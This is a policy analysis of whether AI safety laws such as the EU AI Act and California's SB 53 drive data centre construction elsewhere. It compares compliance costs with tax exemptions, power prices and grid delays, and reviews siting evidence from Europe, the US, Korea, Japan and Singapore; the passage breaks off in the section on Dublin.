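At least 35 states offer tax breaks for data centres, according to *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026). The most valuable is usually an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment, which companies can use again each time they replace the equipment, typically every three to five years. Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and about 90% of the state's industry used it, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission.

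JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) estimates that up to 90% of the building by data centres that used Virginia's tax exemption would not have happened without it, a figure economists call the "but for" share. The analysts calculated that the exemption was worth about 21% of the data centres' operating costs over 20 years, then applied a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had developed from incentives across the country. The scale estimates the "but for" share from the size of the incentive alone, and the analysts acknowledged that it ignores other reasons for choosing a site. Northern Virginia had strong ones, since it was a hub for internet networks long before the exemption existed.

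Georgia used Virginia's figure in its 2022 evaluation, assuming that its own exemption caused 90% of data centre building, because too few companies had used the exemption for the state to publish their data. By 2025 the state could supply records on 34 data centres that had used or applied for the exemption. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, combined these records with a national commercial database and estimated a share of only 30%.

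Justice and Shepherd used a fixed-effects regression, which removes the influence of lasting differences between places, such as climate. They also adjusted for electricity rates, wages, the supply of workers and competition from nearby states with their own exemptions. Their estimate of an exemption's effect could still include the effects of other changes at the same time that the model leaves out, such as a new power line. They measured data centre activity by employment, which they estimated from floor area. A building full of the newest AI chips therefore counts for little more than an ordinary one of the same size, although it costs many times as much.

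Bartik's review of 34 estimates for business incentives of all kinds found that a typical incentive changes between 2% and 25% of location decisions, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?*. This range is compatible with his scale because data centre exemptions are much larger than typical incentives. Georgia's 30% deserves the most weight of these figures because it is the only one based on data about where companies built data centres.

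Georgia gave up $474.2 million through its data centre tax exemption in the 2025 fiscal year, and Justice and Shepherd calculated that the extra activity returned only about $42 million in state taxes. The state auditor first published a much more favourable account of the benefits and corrected it in January 2026, according to GPB's *Error in state auditors data center review inflated job production* (2026). The revised summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), credits the exemption with 8,505 jobs, or 30% of the 28,350 that data centre construction supported in the state that year. At that share, the state is mostly paying for buildings it would have had anyway.

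Industry representatives told JLARC in 2019 that the tax exemption decided the choice when two sites would otherwise cost about the same. They benefit from the exemption, so they have a reason to exaggerate its effect, but Bahar and Wright describe a similar process, in which operators first rule out places that fail a few technical requirements, then compare costs and incentives among the rest.

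A company can also use the comparison to bargain. According to Justice and Shepherd, North Carolina seemed to be Apple's first choice for a data centre in 2009 until Apple showed more interest in Virginia. North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built there. Nobody outside Apple can say whether it would have come without the tax break. Virginia responded with a broader exemption of its own.

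So many states now exempt data centre equipment from sales tax that an exemption gives a state little advantage, though a state without one may be at a disadvantage. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* argues that exempting servers is normal tax policy, because servers are production equipment like a factory's machines. It counts 38 states that exempt new data centre equipment or have no general sales tax, compared with 46 for manufacturing machinery. On this view, a state that taxes servers adds an unusual cost that companies can be expected to avoid.

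In 2026, Virginia's senate wanted to abolish the state's tax exemption for data centres. According to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026), this would be the only sure way to learn whether the exemption was a giveaway or an investment, but a drastic one, because the state might discover too late that the industry needed it.

### Sweden's electricity tax and India's tax holiday

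In 2017 Sweden cut the electricity tax for data centres by about 97%, and in July 2023 it restored the full rate, then about 39 öre per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $37 per megawatt-hour. For a data centre drawing a gigawatt continuously, the restored rate would add about $320 million a year in tax.

Large companies invested in Sweden both before the tax cut and after its reversal. Facebook chose Luleå for a data centre in 2011. In June 2024, less than a year after the full tax returned, Microsoft announced that it would spend about $3.2 billion on cloud and AI computing in the country. The tax may still have reduced the total, but nobody knows what Microsoft would have spent without it. Cryptocurrency miners, whose profits depend heavily on the price of power, had a much stronger reason to leave.

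In its February 2026 budget, India's government announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to provide cloud services to customers worldwide. Without it, running servers in India might have given the Indian tax authorities a claim on some of a foreign company's profits from other countries.

Google had already announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon made large commitments to India that December, so the tax holiday could have caused these plans only if the companies expected it. It may still affect how much they eventually build. It also removed a tax liability that companies could avoid by keeping their servers out of India, which is the kind of liability that should influence where they build. AI safety laws create almost no liability that companies can avoid by locating their servers elsewhere.

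### What a one-gigawatt site costs

Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity differ partly because some count only the power used by the computers, while others count the power used by the whole site, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt on the first measure and about $30 billion on the second.

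Newer chips have raised the price of building a data centre. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports a June 2026 estimate by the research firm Bernstein that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips costs about $47.3 billion. Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, reports nearly identical figures from the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn. The two estimates also match on the number of racks, the cabinets that hold the computers, so they are probably not independent.

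By October, Bernstein had cut its estimate of the capital cost of a 1GW data centre to between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Vera Rubin was the most expensive option, and OpenAI's own chip was among the cheaper ones. Bernstein had lowered its price for a Vera Rubin rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage.

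If the $39.5 billion version holds 3,557 racks, as in Bernstein's June estimate, its computers cost $26.7 billion. The remaining $12.8 billion pays for the land, the building, and the electrical and cooling equipment.

To compare these one-off costs with annual ones, the company can convert them into equal yearly payments that cover the purchase and a return for investors. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* multiplies the cost of computers by 0.24 and the cost of the building by 0.13, which is lower because the building lasts longer. At those rates, the example site costs $6.4 billion a year for computers and $1.7 billion a year for everything else.

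Epoch AI also calculates an average American industrial electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, weighted by where companies are building data centres. A site drawing one gigawatt continuously uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $730 million at that price. This brings the site's total cost to about $8.8 billion a year, before staff, maintenance and local taxes. Epoch AI's own model of a slightly different site gives $8.5 billion.

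### Power, delay and tax

Electricity is about 8% of the yearly cost in this example. Justice and Shepherd's figure of about three-quarters is a share of operating expenses, which leave out the purchase of the computers. Raising the power price by $10 per megawatt-hour would add $88 million a year, or 1% of the total.

Local power costs can change by more than that. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Abreu reports in *Powering AI* that the price of this capacity rose from about $29 to $333 per megawatt per day within a few auctions. If a utility passed on the whole increase, the example site would pay about $111 million more a year.

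Differences in power prices between countries can be much larger. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, the British price was about four times Epoch AI's average. At four times the average, the example site would pay $2.2 billion more a year, a quarter of its total cost. The same price gap would have cost OpenAI's much smaller British plan around $130 million a year.

A six-month wait for a grid connection costs a company about $830 million if the building is finished but the chips are in use elsewhere. If the chips sit idle too, the cost is about $4 billion, because they lose value as newer ones come out. Companies typically compare the cost of sites over 15 to 20 years, according to JLARC. Spreading the cost of the delay over a similar period, using Epoch AI's factor for buildings, gives $108 million a year without the chips and $525 million with them. These figures leave out the profit the company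 would have made in those six months.

Losing a sales-tax exemption would also be expensive. At a rate of 6%, about what Northern Virginia charges, the tax on $26.7 billion of computers is $1.6 billion. That adds about $385 million to the yearly cost, as much as raising the power price by $44 per megawatt-hour would.

| Change at the one-gigawatt site | Added cost per year | Share of yearly cost | Could another site avoid it? |
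|---|---|---|---|
| Power costs $10 more per megawatt-hour | $88 million | 1.0% | Yes |
| Six-month delay, building idle | $108 million | 1.2% | Yes |
| Six-month delay, building and chips idle | $525 million | 6.0% | Yes |
| No exemption from a 6% sales tax | $385 million | 4.4% | Yes |
| AI safety duties, on a high assumption | $100 million | 1.1% | No |

The results depend on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI's estimated annual cost for the site it modelled rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if computers last only three years. Power would then be an even smaller share of the cost, while sales tax would matter more because the company would replace its computers more often.

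### What AI safety laws cost

Official estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act mostly cover high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that a high-risk system costing about €170,000 would need roughly €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. The assessment did not include the duties on general-purpose models, which were added later in the negotiations.

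The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes technology regulation, predicted in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It relied on a study for the Commission that put the overhead at up to 17% of a system's cost. The study's researchers objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk products from companies with no quality management system. The prediction also covered spending on AI products across Europe, so even if it had been right, it would be of little use for estimating the effect on data centres.

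Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several AI models to estimate the work that an early version of New York's RAISE Act would require for the largest models. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours in the first year, or about one or two full-time employees. This is weak evidence because the AI models had no records of actual compliance, and they may have left out expensive work such as safety testing and protecting a model's weights.

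The table therefore uses a much higher figure of $100 million a year, which assumes that a developer employs 200 people at $500,000 each purely to meet its legal duties. It assigns the whole sum to one site, although a large developer would spread it over many. Some of the 200 would probably do the same work without a law, since the leading developers published safety frameworks before any state required them.

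Moving the data centre would not save any of the $100 million, because the duties apply to the developer and its models. The developer would need to guard a model's weights just as much in Texas as in Frankfurt.

The same sum could influence siting if a state charged it to whoever ran the computers there, which would be like raising the power price by about $11 per megawatt-hour. Justice and Shepherd's results allow a rough guess at the effect. If an exemption worth about $385 million a year accounts for 30% of building, and companies respond in proportion to the money, a $100 million charge would deter about 8% of building. The true figure could be quite different, because Georgia's data centres are mostly far smaller than a gigawatt and companies may ignore small differences altogether, but it would probably be well above zero.

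### Fines

The EU's largest fine for a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 3% of its worldwide turnover. That is about four times the yearly value of the tax exemption, so the risk of a fine may look large enough to affect where the developer builds.

The size of the fine depends on the developer's sales. If the developer thinks it has a 2% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine, the expected cost is $30 million a year whether it trains its models in Texas, Norway or Germany, because its sales are the same in each case. Moving would help only if it made a violation less likely or harder to discover, and the Commission's powers to investigate apply wherever the servers are.

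California's fines don't depend on where a data centre is built either, and they are much smaller. Ten violations of SB 53, each fined the maximum $1 million, would cost about as much as running the example site for ten hours.

### The cost of a delayed product

Compliance may cost a developer more by delaying products than by creating paperwork. If a developer holds a model back to finish tests or wait for legal advice, the computers that would have run it earn less in the meantime.

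The example site costs about $24 million a day. Leaving it idle for 16 days a year would cost as much as losing the sales-tax exemption, and fewer than four idle days would cost as much as the $10 difference in power prices. Delays of that length are plausible, but a developer short of computing power would use the machines during a delay to run an older model or train the next one. If that work were worth 90% as much as the delayed work, the delay would have to last about 160 days a year to match the lost exemption.

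The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld a share of releases four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain. That gap gives a sense of how large the effect might be. Suppose the AI Act caused the whole gap, every affected release stayed out of Europe for a full year, and 4% of the computing that serves European customers stood idle as a result. A one-gigawatt site that served only Europeans would then lose about $350 million a year, nearly as much as it would lose without a tax exemption.

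That is close to a worst case. If the idle computers did other work worth 90% as much, the loss would fall to about $35 million. The AI Act is also unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Moving the site would not recover the money in either case, because customers would be waiting for the model wherever it ran. A site used for training would lose nothing directly, but a country whose customers wait for new models may need fewer computers to run them.

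## Where companies built after AI laws passed

If AI safety duties cost a developer the same wherever its computers are, data centre construction should continue much as before when a government adopts them. One way to test this is to compare the change in data centre capacity after each law with the change over the same period in a similar place that passed no such law. This is difficult because data centres take years to build and all the laws are recent.

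### Announced, under construction and operating

Announcements are the earliest sign of how companies respond to a law, but the least reliable. By the end of April 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). That is almost as much as the 10.9 gigawatts in all the main American markets tracked by the property firm CBRE in mid-2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. A contract is firmer than a press release, but companies still had to build most of the capacity OpenAI had contracted.

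The gap between what is planned and what is likely to open is even wider in Europe. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) analysed thousands of projects and found that Europe's plans could increase data centres' electricity use tenfold. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) cites models in which data centres' energy use grows by 13% a year from 2023 to 2030, reaching about 2.4 times the 2023 level. The figures don't cover exactly the same projects or years, but the gap suggests companies will finish many planned sites late or never.

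Capacity under construction is a better measure, because a company has begun to spend money that it can't recover by moving. Operating capacity is the most reliable measure but the slowest to change, and even a finished building may not be operating. In November 2025, six weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, Bloomberg reported that two new 48-megawatt data centres in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, might stand empty for years because the local utility could not yet supply them with power. The two sites would have added to a count of California's data centre buildings but not to a count of its working computers, for reasons unrelated to SB 53.

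Operating capacity is almost useless for judging the newest laws, because data centres open years after companies choose their sites. Suppose a company chose a site in Frankfurt on 1 August 2024, the day the EU's AI Act entered into force. Permits in Europe often take more than 48 months, according to *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The European Commission puts the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in established hubs such as Frankfurt and three to five years in newer markets such as Spain. Even if the company pursued the permits and the grid connection at the same time, the Frankfurt site could hardly open before 2031, and a Spanish one would probably open in late 2028 or 2029. Almost every large data centre that opened in the EU by the end of 2026 must therefore be on a site chosen before the act became law.

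Companies could have reacted as early as 2021, when the Commission proposed the act. But the first draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so a developer choosing a site that year had little reason to expect them.

European records are also incomplete. EU rules require larger data centres to report their energy performance, but only 36% had done so by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU tells Big Tech to align AI data centres with climate goals*.

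### Europe was behind before the AI Act

In March 2025 the EU had 4.8% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, compared with 74.4% in the United States and 14.1% in China. Shamir and Negele (2025) report these figures in *RAND Europe’s response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, citing research by Epoch AI and RAND colleagues. They warn that the data cover only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputers and overrepresent government machines. The true shares could be quite different, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

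The AI Act had been in force for seven months by then, but its duties on general-purpose models were still five months away. The figures are therefore best read as a baseline, showing how far behind Europe was before those duties applied. A later count by the same method could show whether the gap grew faster afterwards. Shamir and Negele did expect the gap to grow, but they attributed this to the scale of investment elsewhere. The EU's planned "gigafactories", large AI sites with public backing, would hold more than 100,000 chips each, while others were planning sites with up to 2 million.

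The Commission's impact assessment is not a reliable source for how much European data centre capacity has grown since 2022, because its figures for 2022 and 2025 must measure different things. According to the assessment, Europe had about 1 megawatt of capacity for every 100,000 people in 2022, when the United States had 12, and the EU had 2.75 megawatts in 2025. Those figures suggest that European capacity nearly tripled in three years, with much of the growth coming after the AI Act passed. But the assessment also puts the EU's share of world capacity in 2025 at 20% and the American share at 42%. If the EU's 12.4 gigawatts is 20% of the total, the United States had about 26 gigawatts, or 7.7 megawatts per 100,000 people. American capacity can't have fallen by a third during the biggest building boom in the industry's history, so the apparent growth in Europe may not be real either.

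### Full buildings and rising rents

Rents and vacancies are more informative because the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models fall on developers, who are tenants or customers of data centres, rather than on the companies that build them. If those duties drove AI work out of Europe, vacancies there should rise and rents should fall.

The European Commission reports that data-centre vacancy in Europe's main markets fell to a record low of 7.4%, and that asking prices for a 100-kilowatt lease have risen by 51% since 2022. It expected customers to take up another 854 megawatts in 2025, which would be the third year in a row that take-up exceeded new supply. It estimates that EU capacity was almost 3 gigawatts short of demand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run clouds and also develop AI models regulated by the EU's AI Act, are expected to account for 65% of European demand by 2028.

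This is good evidence against a large departure of AI work, but it can't rule out a small one. "Europe" in these market figures usually includes Britain, which has no AI safety statute. Demand might also have been even higher without the act. Space was scarcer still in the main American markets, where vacancy was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, although that figure is later than the European one and may use a different definition. Part of the rise in European rents must also come from general inflation and higher power prices.

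The AI Act also doesn't explain where in Europe companies build. It applies equally in all 27 EU countries, yet Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland hold 65% of the EU's capacity. Construction has begun to spread beyond the five old hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, which have over 60% of operating capacity but only about half of what is new or planned. The act covers four of those hubs and most of the newer markets, so crowded grids are a much better explanation for the shift.

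### Commitments made after the act

The largest European investment commitments came soon after the AI Act's first provisions took effect. On 2 February 2025 the EU began applying the act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring. Just over a week later, at a summit in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The largest investors were the United Arab Emirates, with €30 billion to €50 billion for a campus of up to a gigawatt, and the Canadian firm Brookfield, with €20 billion.

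At $35 billion to $47 billion a gigawatt, €109 billion would pay for about 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or up to a quarter of the EU's total in 2025. Very little of that capacity could have been operating by the end of 2026. The backers of the best-known project, a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028.

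France had unusual advantages. It generates more electricity than it uses, mostly from nuclear plants, and the government had selected sites where developers could expect quicker permits and connections. The French commitments show that investors were willing to promise large sums to a country under the AI Act when it had power to sell, but not how much more they would have promised without the act.

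Developers kept planning data centres in the EU after its duties on general-purpose AI models began in August 2025. That autumn, Google announced €5 billion for Belgium and €5.5 billion for Germany, and Microsoft announced $10 billion for an AI site at Sines in Portugal. Both companies sell general-purpose models in the EU, so they would owe the same duties even if they built in Morocco instead. But much of this money builds on existing sites and customer relationships, and a company could announce a large sum while quietly scaling back its European plans.

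The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for only four months, which is too short a time to show any effect on construction. The sites that companies chose under enforcement will not begin to open in large numbers until 2028 or later.

Britain is the closest comparison to the EU. It has no AI safety statute, its power is expensive, and London's grid is as crowded as Frankfurt's. Stargate UK stalled despite the light rules. But one project is a poor sample, and a proper comparison would need British and EU construction figures collected in the same way for several years before and after August 2025.

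### What the EU blames

The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to fix the shortage of data centres. The proposal's impact assessment lists four main obstacles to building them: permits, suitable land, grid connections and capital. It also lists high energy prices and, in some places, water. It doesn't list the AI Act, which it describes as setting rules on AI without addressing computing.

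The regulations that the assessment criticises apply to data centre buildings, not AI models. Germany requires data centres to use renewable energy and recover heat, Poland requires different permits for different types of site, and Bulgaria's zoning law has no suitable category for data centres. The Commission argues that these differences between national rules make Europe less attractive to investors.

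The Commission wrote the AI Act, so it had a reason not to list it as an obstacle. The people it consulted had less reason to leave it out. The Commission received 436 responses, and its contractors ran more than 60 interviews and a survey with over 250 replies. Every small company that answered its questionnaire on the subject rated access to the grid as an important problem. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, sent in recommendations in July 2025, a month before the Act's duties on models began. It put faster permits first, zoning second, and a request to "avoid asymmetric regulation", which could cover almost any law, fourth (CCIA Europe, 2025). The consultation was about cloud and computing capacity, which would steer respondents towards permits. Still, a lobby group that thought the AI Act was driving data centres out of Europe could have put it first.

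Electricity prices show how large the named obstacles are. The table uses the Commission's industrial price figures. The last column is the extra yearly cost of a site that draws one gigawatt continuously, compared with the same site in the United States.

| Place | Price per kilowatt-hour | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | €0.090 | – |
| Finland | €0.101 | €96 million |
| Sweden | €0.121 | €272 million |
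| EU average | €0.190 | €876 million |
| Germany | €0.275 | €1.6 billion |
| Ireland | €0.296 | €1.8 billion |

The European prices are for medium-sized users, and a gigawatt site would negotiate much lower ones, so the real gaps are smaller. But a company could still save far more by choosing Finland over Germany than by escaping the AI Act, even if the act's duties cost $100 million a year, which is a high assumption. In Finland it would also remain under the act. Ireland has the highest prices in the table but became a hub anyway, which the Commission attributes to its undersea cables, low corporate tax and supportive government.

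Germany illustrates another of the Commission's points, that an obstacle can exist for years before it has much effect. Germany was slow to grant permits for years but still became a major hub because companies wanted to be near its customers and networks. Slow permitting began to hold back construction only when demand surged. An AI law could similarly matter little while power is scarce and more once several places can supply it.

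Under the proposal, countries that are adding data centres would have to designate "acceleration zones" with simpler permits and a single office for information. The Commission could also name individual sites as strategic projects. Public bodies would have to buy cloud services that meet at least the lowest of four levels of protection from foreign control. The aim is to triple EU capacity in five to seven years and meet the whole need by 2035. The Centre for Future Generations wanted a firmer rule that would presume approval if officials had not objected within 180 days. It points out that Elon Musk's company xAI got its first large data centre running in about four months, although this was partly because it took over an abandoned factory that already had most of its permits.

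The European Data Centre Association, which represents data centre owners, welcomed the European Commission's proposal as "an important step" (EUDCA (2026)). In November the European Parliament was still working on it, and members wanted to go further in reducing dependence on foreign cloud companies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Several groups, mostly from outside the EU, object that the proposal discriminates against foreign suppliers. If they are right, the act could deter American cloud operators from building in Europe, though the cause would be a preference for European suppliers rather than a safety rule.

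The European Commission is preparing a sustainability label for data centres, and its draft did not count nuclear power as clean. Ten governments, led by France and Finland, objected, and some warned that the label could push AI investment out of Europe, according to The Next Web. This warning is more plausible than the similar one about the AI Act, because the label would apply to the data centre itself, so a company could avoid a bad rating by building elsewhere.

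### California and New York

California's experience best fits the view that AI laws repel data centres. Its governor signed the AI safety law SB 53 in September 2025. Six weeks later Anthropic, a San Francisco company covered by the law, announced that it would spend $50 billion on data centres with Fluidstack, which builds and runs AI computing sites. The first ones would be in Texas and New York.

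The details suggest that Anthropic wasn't trying to escape regulation. It had publicly supported SB 53, which applies to its models wherever it trains them. It was already using a very large Amazon site in Indiana, which the companies had planned well before the law existed. New York was also an odd choice for avoiding regulation, because its legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, in a version stricter than California's law, and the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. Having a server in the state might even bring a developer under the act, although Anthropic would be covered anyway because it sells to New Yorkers.

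Power is a likelier reason for the choice. In August 2025 Fluidstack rented several hundred megawatts at Lake Mariner, on the site of a closed coal plant in western New York. Anthropic's announcement did not name its New York site, but a location like that offers a large grid connection years sooner than a new application would. Anthropic is also unusual in its reputation for favouring safety rules, and a developer that disliked them might have chosen differently.

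States with AI laws don't stand out in the broader American figures either. In the first half of 2026, the first six months in which SB 53 applied, Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the market with the most capacity under construction, according to Vincent. Neither Georgia nor Virginia has a safety law on AI models, so the biggest reported change in the ranking was between two places with equally light AI rules. It came as local approvals became a constraint on building, alongside power and fibre. Differences between markets that are unrelated to AI laws are large enough to hide any modest effect of SB 53.

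California's capacity was already growing slowly before the law, so a fair test would compare how fast the state fell behind Texas or Arizona before and after the law passed.

New York's act is untested because enforcement has not begun. The final text has been known since March, so a company could already have dropped a site from its shortlist, but it is far too soon for anyone outside the company to notice.

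### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies had more than a year to change their plans before the law took effect, and in that time they announced large projects. In June 2025 Amazon and the Korean conglomerate SK agreed to build an AI data centre of about 100 megawatts in the industrial city of Ulsan. They broke ground that August and expect the whole site to be running in 2029. In October OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK for data centres in South Korea, and Amazon promised a further $5 billion by 2031. Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to Korean companies. At about two kilowatts a chip, including cooling, those would need roughly 520 megawatts.

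Of these, Ulsan is the strongest evidence, because construction has started. OpenAI's agreements committed it to very little, and such plans can end as Stargate UK did. The chips had state backing, since the government was to take more than 50,000 for its own projects. A state that buys chips and regulates models may gain data centres because of the purchases and despite the regulation. The Korean act's tiny and mostly deferred fines also helped, so its record is weak evidence of how a law with heavier penalties would affect construction.

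Japan chose a lighter approach. Under its AI law of May 2025, the government promotes research and asks companies to cooperate, with no fines. Japan has attracted the same investors as South Korea. In 2024, a year before Japan had an AI law, Amazon promised 2.26 trillion yen (about $15 billion), Oracle $8 billion and Microsoft $2.9 billion. Both countries have rich customers, good networks and a shortage of sites with power near the capital. The comparison includes only one country with each type of law, and most of the money is still unspent, so it can't isolate the effect of Korea's law. But there's no sign that investors are choosing Japan instead of Korea.

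### Studies of AI law and investment

Economists have predicted how AI laws will affect investment, but good measurements are scarce. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published two years before the AI Act became law, argued that companies might move capital and staff out of the EU market or delay investing there. It said two things would limit this effect. Money leaving Europe would compete with money already invested elsewhere and lower the returns there, and companies that did get established in Europe would face fewer rivals because the act would make entry harder. The paper predicted a much bigger reaction if the law covered research and development as well as finished products, and considered this the feature most likely to push work abroad. The EU ultimately exempted most research done before a model goes on sale.

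The closest measured result comes from privacy law. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture funding for EU and American start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American firms, the European ones raised money less often and in smaller amounts. The comparison is sound and suggests that regulation can reduce investment. But it covers young companies, for which legal costs are a large share of spending, whereas the heaviest duties in the AI Act fall on a handful of the largest developers. It also measures funding for businesses rather than spending on buildings.

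Venture funding data for AI are hard to use. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but a single entry in the data accounted for most of that. Among the EU's 27 members the share was only 27.8%, and funding had not recovered beyond its 2021 level. Someone could cite the 65% figure to defend the AI Act or the EU figures to blame it, but neither would test the act's effect, because the low EU level is given without a comparison and 2021 was a peak year for venture capital nearly everywhere. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, so one funding round can change a whole country's result.

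The same paper shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. The median of a published index of AI hiring in 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023, then jumped to 6.8 in 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, and 8.0 in 2025. The Act is not a plausible explanation for the rise, which came about eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT and partly restored the level of 2018 to 2020. The researchers also checked whether countries with more venture capital hired more AI staff the following year. They did when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between countries and years (p = 0.048), but the link disappeared without those adjustments and when the researchers looked at industries instead. Neither the hiring trend nor the venture capital analysis tests the effect of a law.

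### What else changed at the same time

A rising count of data centres after an AI law is weak evidence that the law didn't discourage construction, because the count has been rising almost everywhere. Cawley (2026) reports in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* that vacancies are shrinking worldwide and AI companies take new space as soon as builders finish it. The boom also hides losses, since a country whose capacity grew by 90% with a law would look like a success even if it would have doubled without one.

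The places that passed these laws are rich, with large markets and many AI companies, and they would attract data centres whatever their AI rules. This may hide some of the construction the laws deter. The same places tend to have crowded grids, expensive land and organised local opposition, which slow construction and may make the laws seem to deter more than they do. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and it probably differs from place to place. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, found that money and demand were still accelerating in the summer of 2026 while power, staff and local opposition held projects back.

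Data centre policy also changed in the places used for comparison. On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres and offer federal land for them. The EU's duties on AI models began ten days later. If American construction pulls ahead of European construction from that summer, both events fit the timing equally well, and the American order applied directly to buildings. The EU's public funding for gigafactories, announced in February 2025, favoured building in Europe instead.

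Only the EU, South Korea and three American states have passed AI safety laws, and all EU members share one law. Having so few places to compare with the rest of the world limits what even perfect data could show.

The AI Act could deter some data centre construction in the EU without the effect being noticed. To meet its target of tripling 12.4 gigawatts of capacity in seven years, the EU would have to grow by about 17% a year, or about 2.1 gigawatts in the first year. If the AI Act deterred 5% of that, the loss would be around 105 megawatts, equal to one site the size of Ulsan. A single late transformer or lost permit could cause the same shortfall.

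A 30% loss would be about 630 megawatts a year, and should be visible within a few years if someone kept consistent records. The European Commission's proposal includes regular monitoring of EU capacity, demand and the gap between them. This monitoring would begin only after the AI Act's duties had taken effect, so it would provide no baseline from before then.

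## What happened where new data centres were restricted

Directly restricting data centre construction can have a far larger effect than the 5% loss that might go unnoticed under the AI Act. Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam stopped or slowed new data centres before the AI boom, and many American states and counties did so in 2026. Demand visibly moved abroad from Singapore, but it is harder to tell where it went in the other cases.

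### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It has little spare land, and by 2020 data centres used about 7% of its electricity. The government ended the pause in January 2022 but released new capacity slowly, through a competition that favoured efficient designs. In July 2023 it shared about 80 megawatts among four winning bids. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts on top of the 1,400 or so already in use.

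Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data centres when the pause began. The market research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of capacity there in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024. The later figure includes planned sites and sites under construction. A few hundred megawatts were running in 2024, though few places have ever grown even that fast.

Johor was an easy substitute for Singapore. It had cheaper land and more available power, and data can cross the strait and return in a millisecond or two, so most customers in Singapore would not notice the distance. Singapore's privacy law also lets companies process personal data abroad if they protect it. The Chinese data centre company GDS evidently treated the two places as one market. It announced a campus in Johor in 2021, during the pause, and was among the companies selected to build in Singapore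 two years later.

Singapore's pause cannot explain all of Johor's growth. Singapore took decades to build 1,400 megawatts, so even without the pause it would probably not have added nearly as much again in three years. Most of Johor's projects came after 2022, when demand for AI computing was rising everywhere. Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also rent computing in Malaysia, partly because American export rules limit the chips they can buy for use at home. The pause and the export rules therefore both pushed work towards Johor. AI safety rules played no part, because neither Singapore nor Malaysia had a binding law on AI models in those years.

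Johor later became more selective too. By November 2024, a state committee had rejected nearly 30% of the applications it had considered, because of worries about water and power.

### Dublin and Amsterdam

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, most of it around Dublin. In November 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to judge each new application for a grid connection by whether the local grid had spare capacity and whether the applicant could generate its own power or cut its use on request. In practice this halted new connections around Dublin, and EirGrid did not expect to resume them until about 2028.

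Data centres' electricity use kept rising despite the halt, from about 4 terawatt-hours in 2021 to about 7 in 2024, or 22% of the national total. The halt had closed the queue to new applicants, but companies that already had connection contracts went on filling their buildings. Consumption figures alone therefore don't show the halt's effect.

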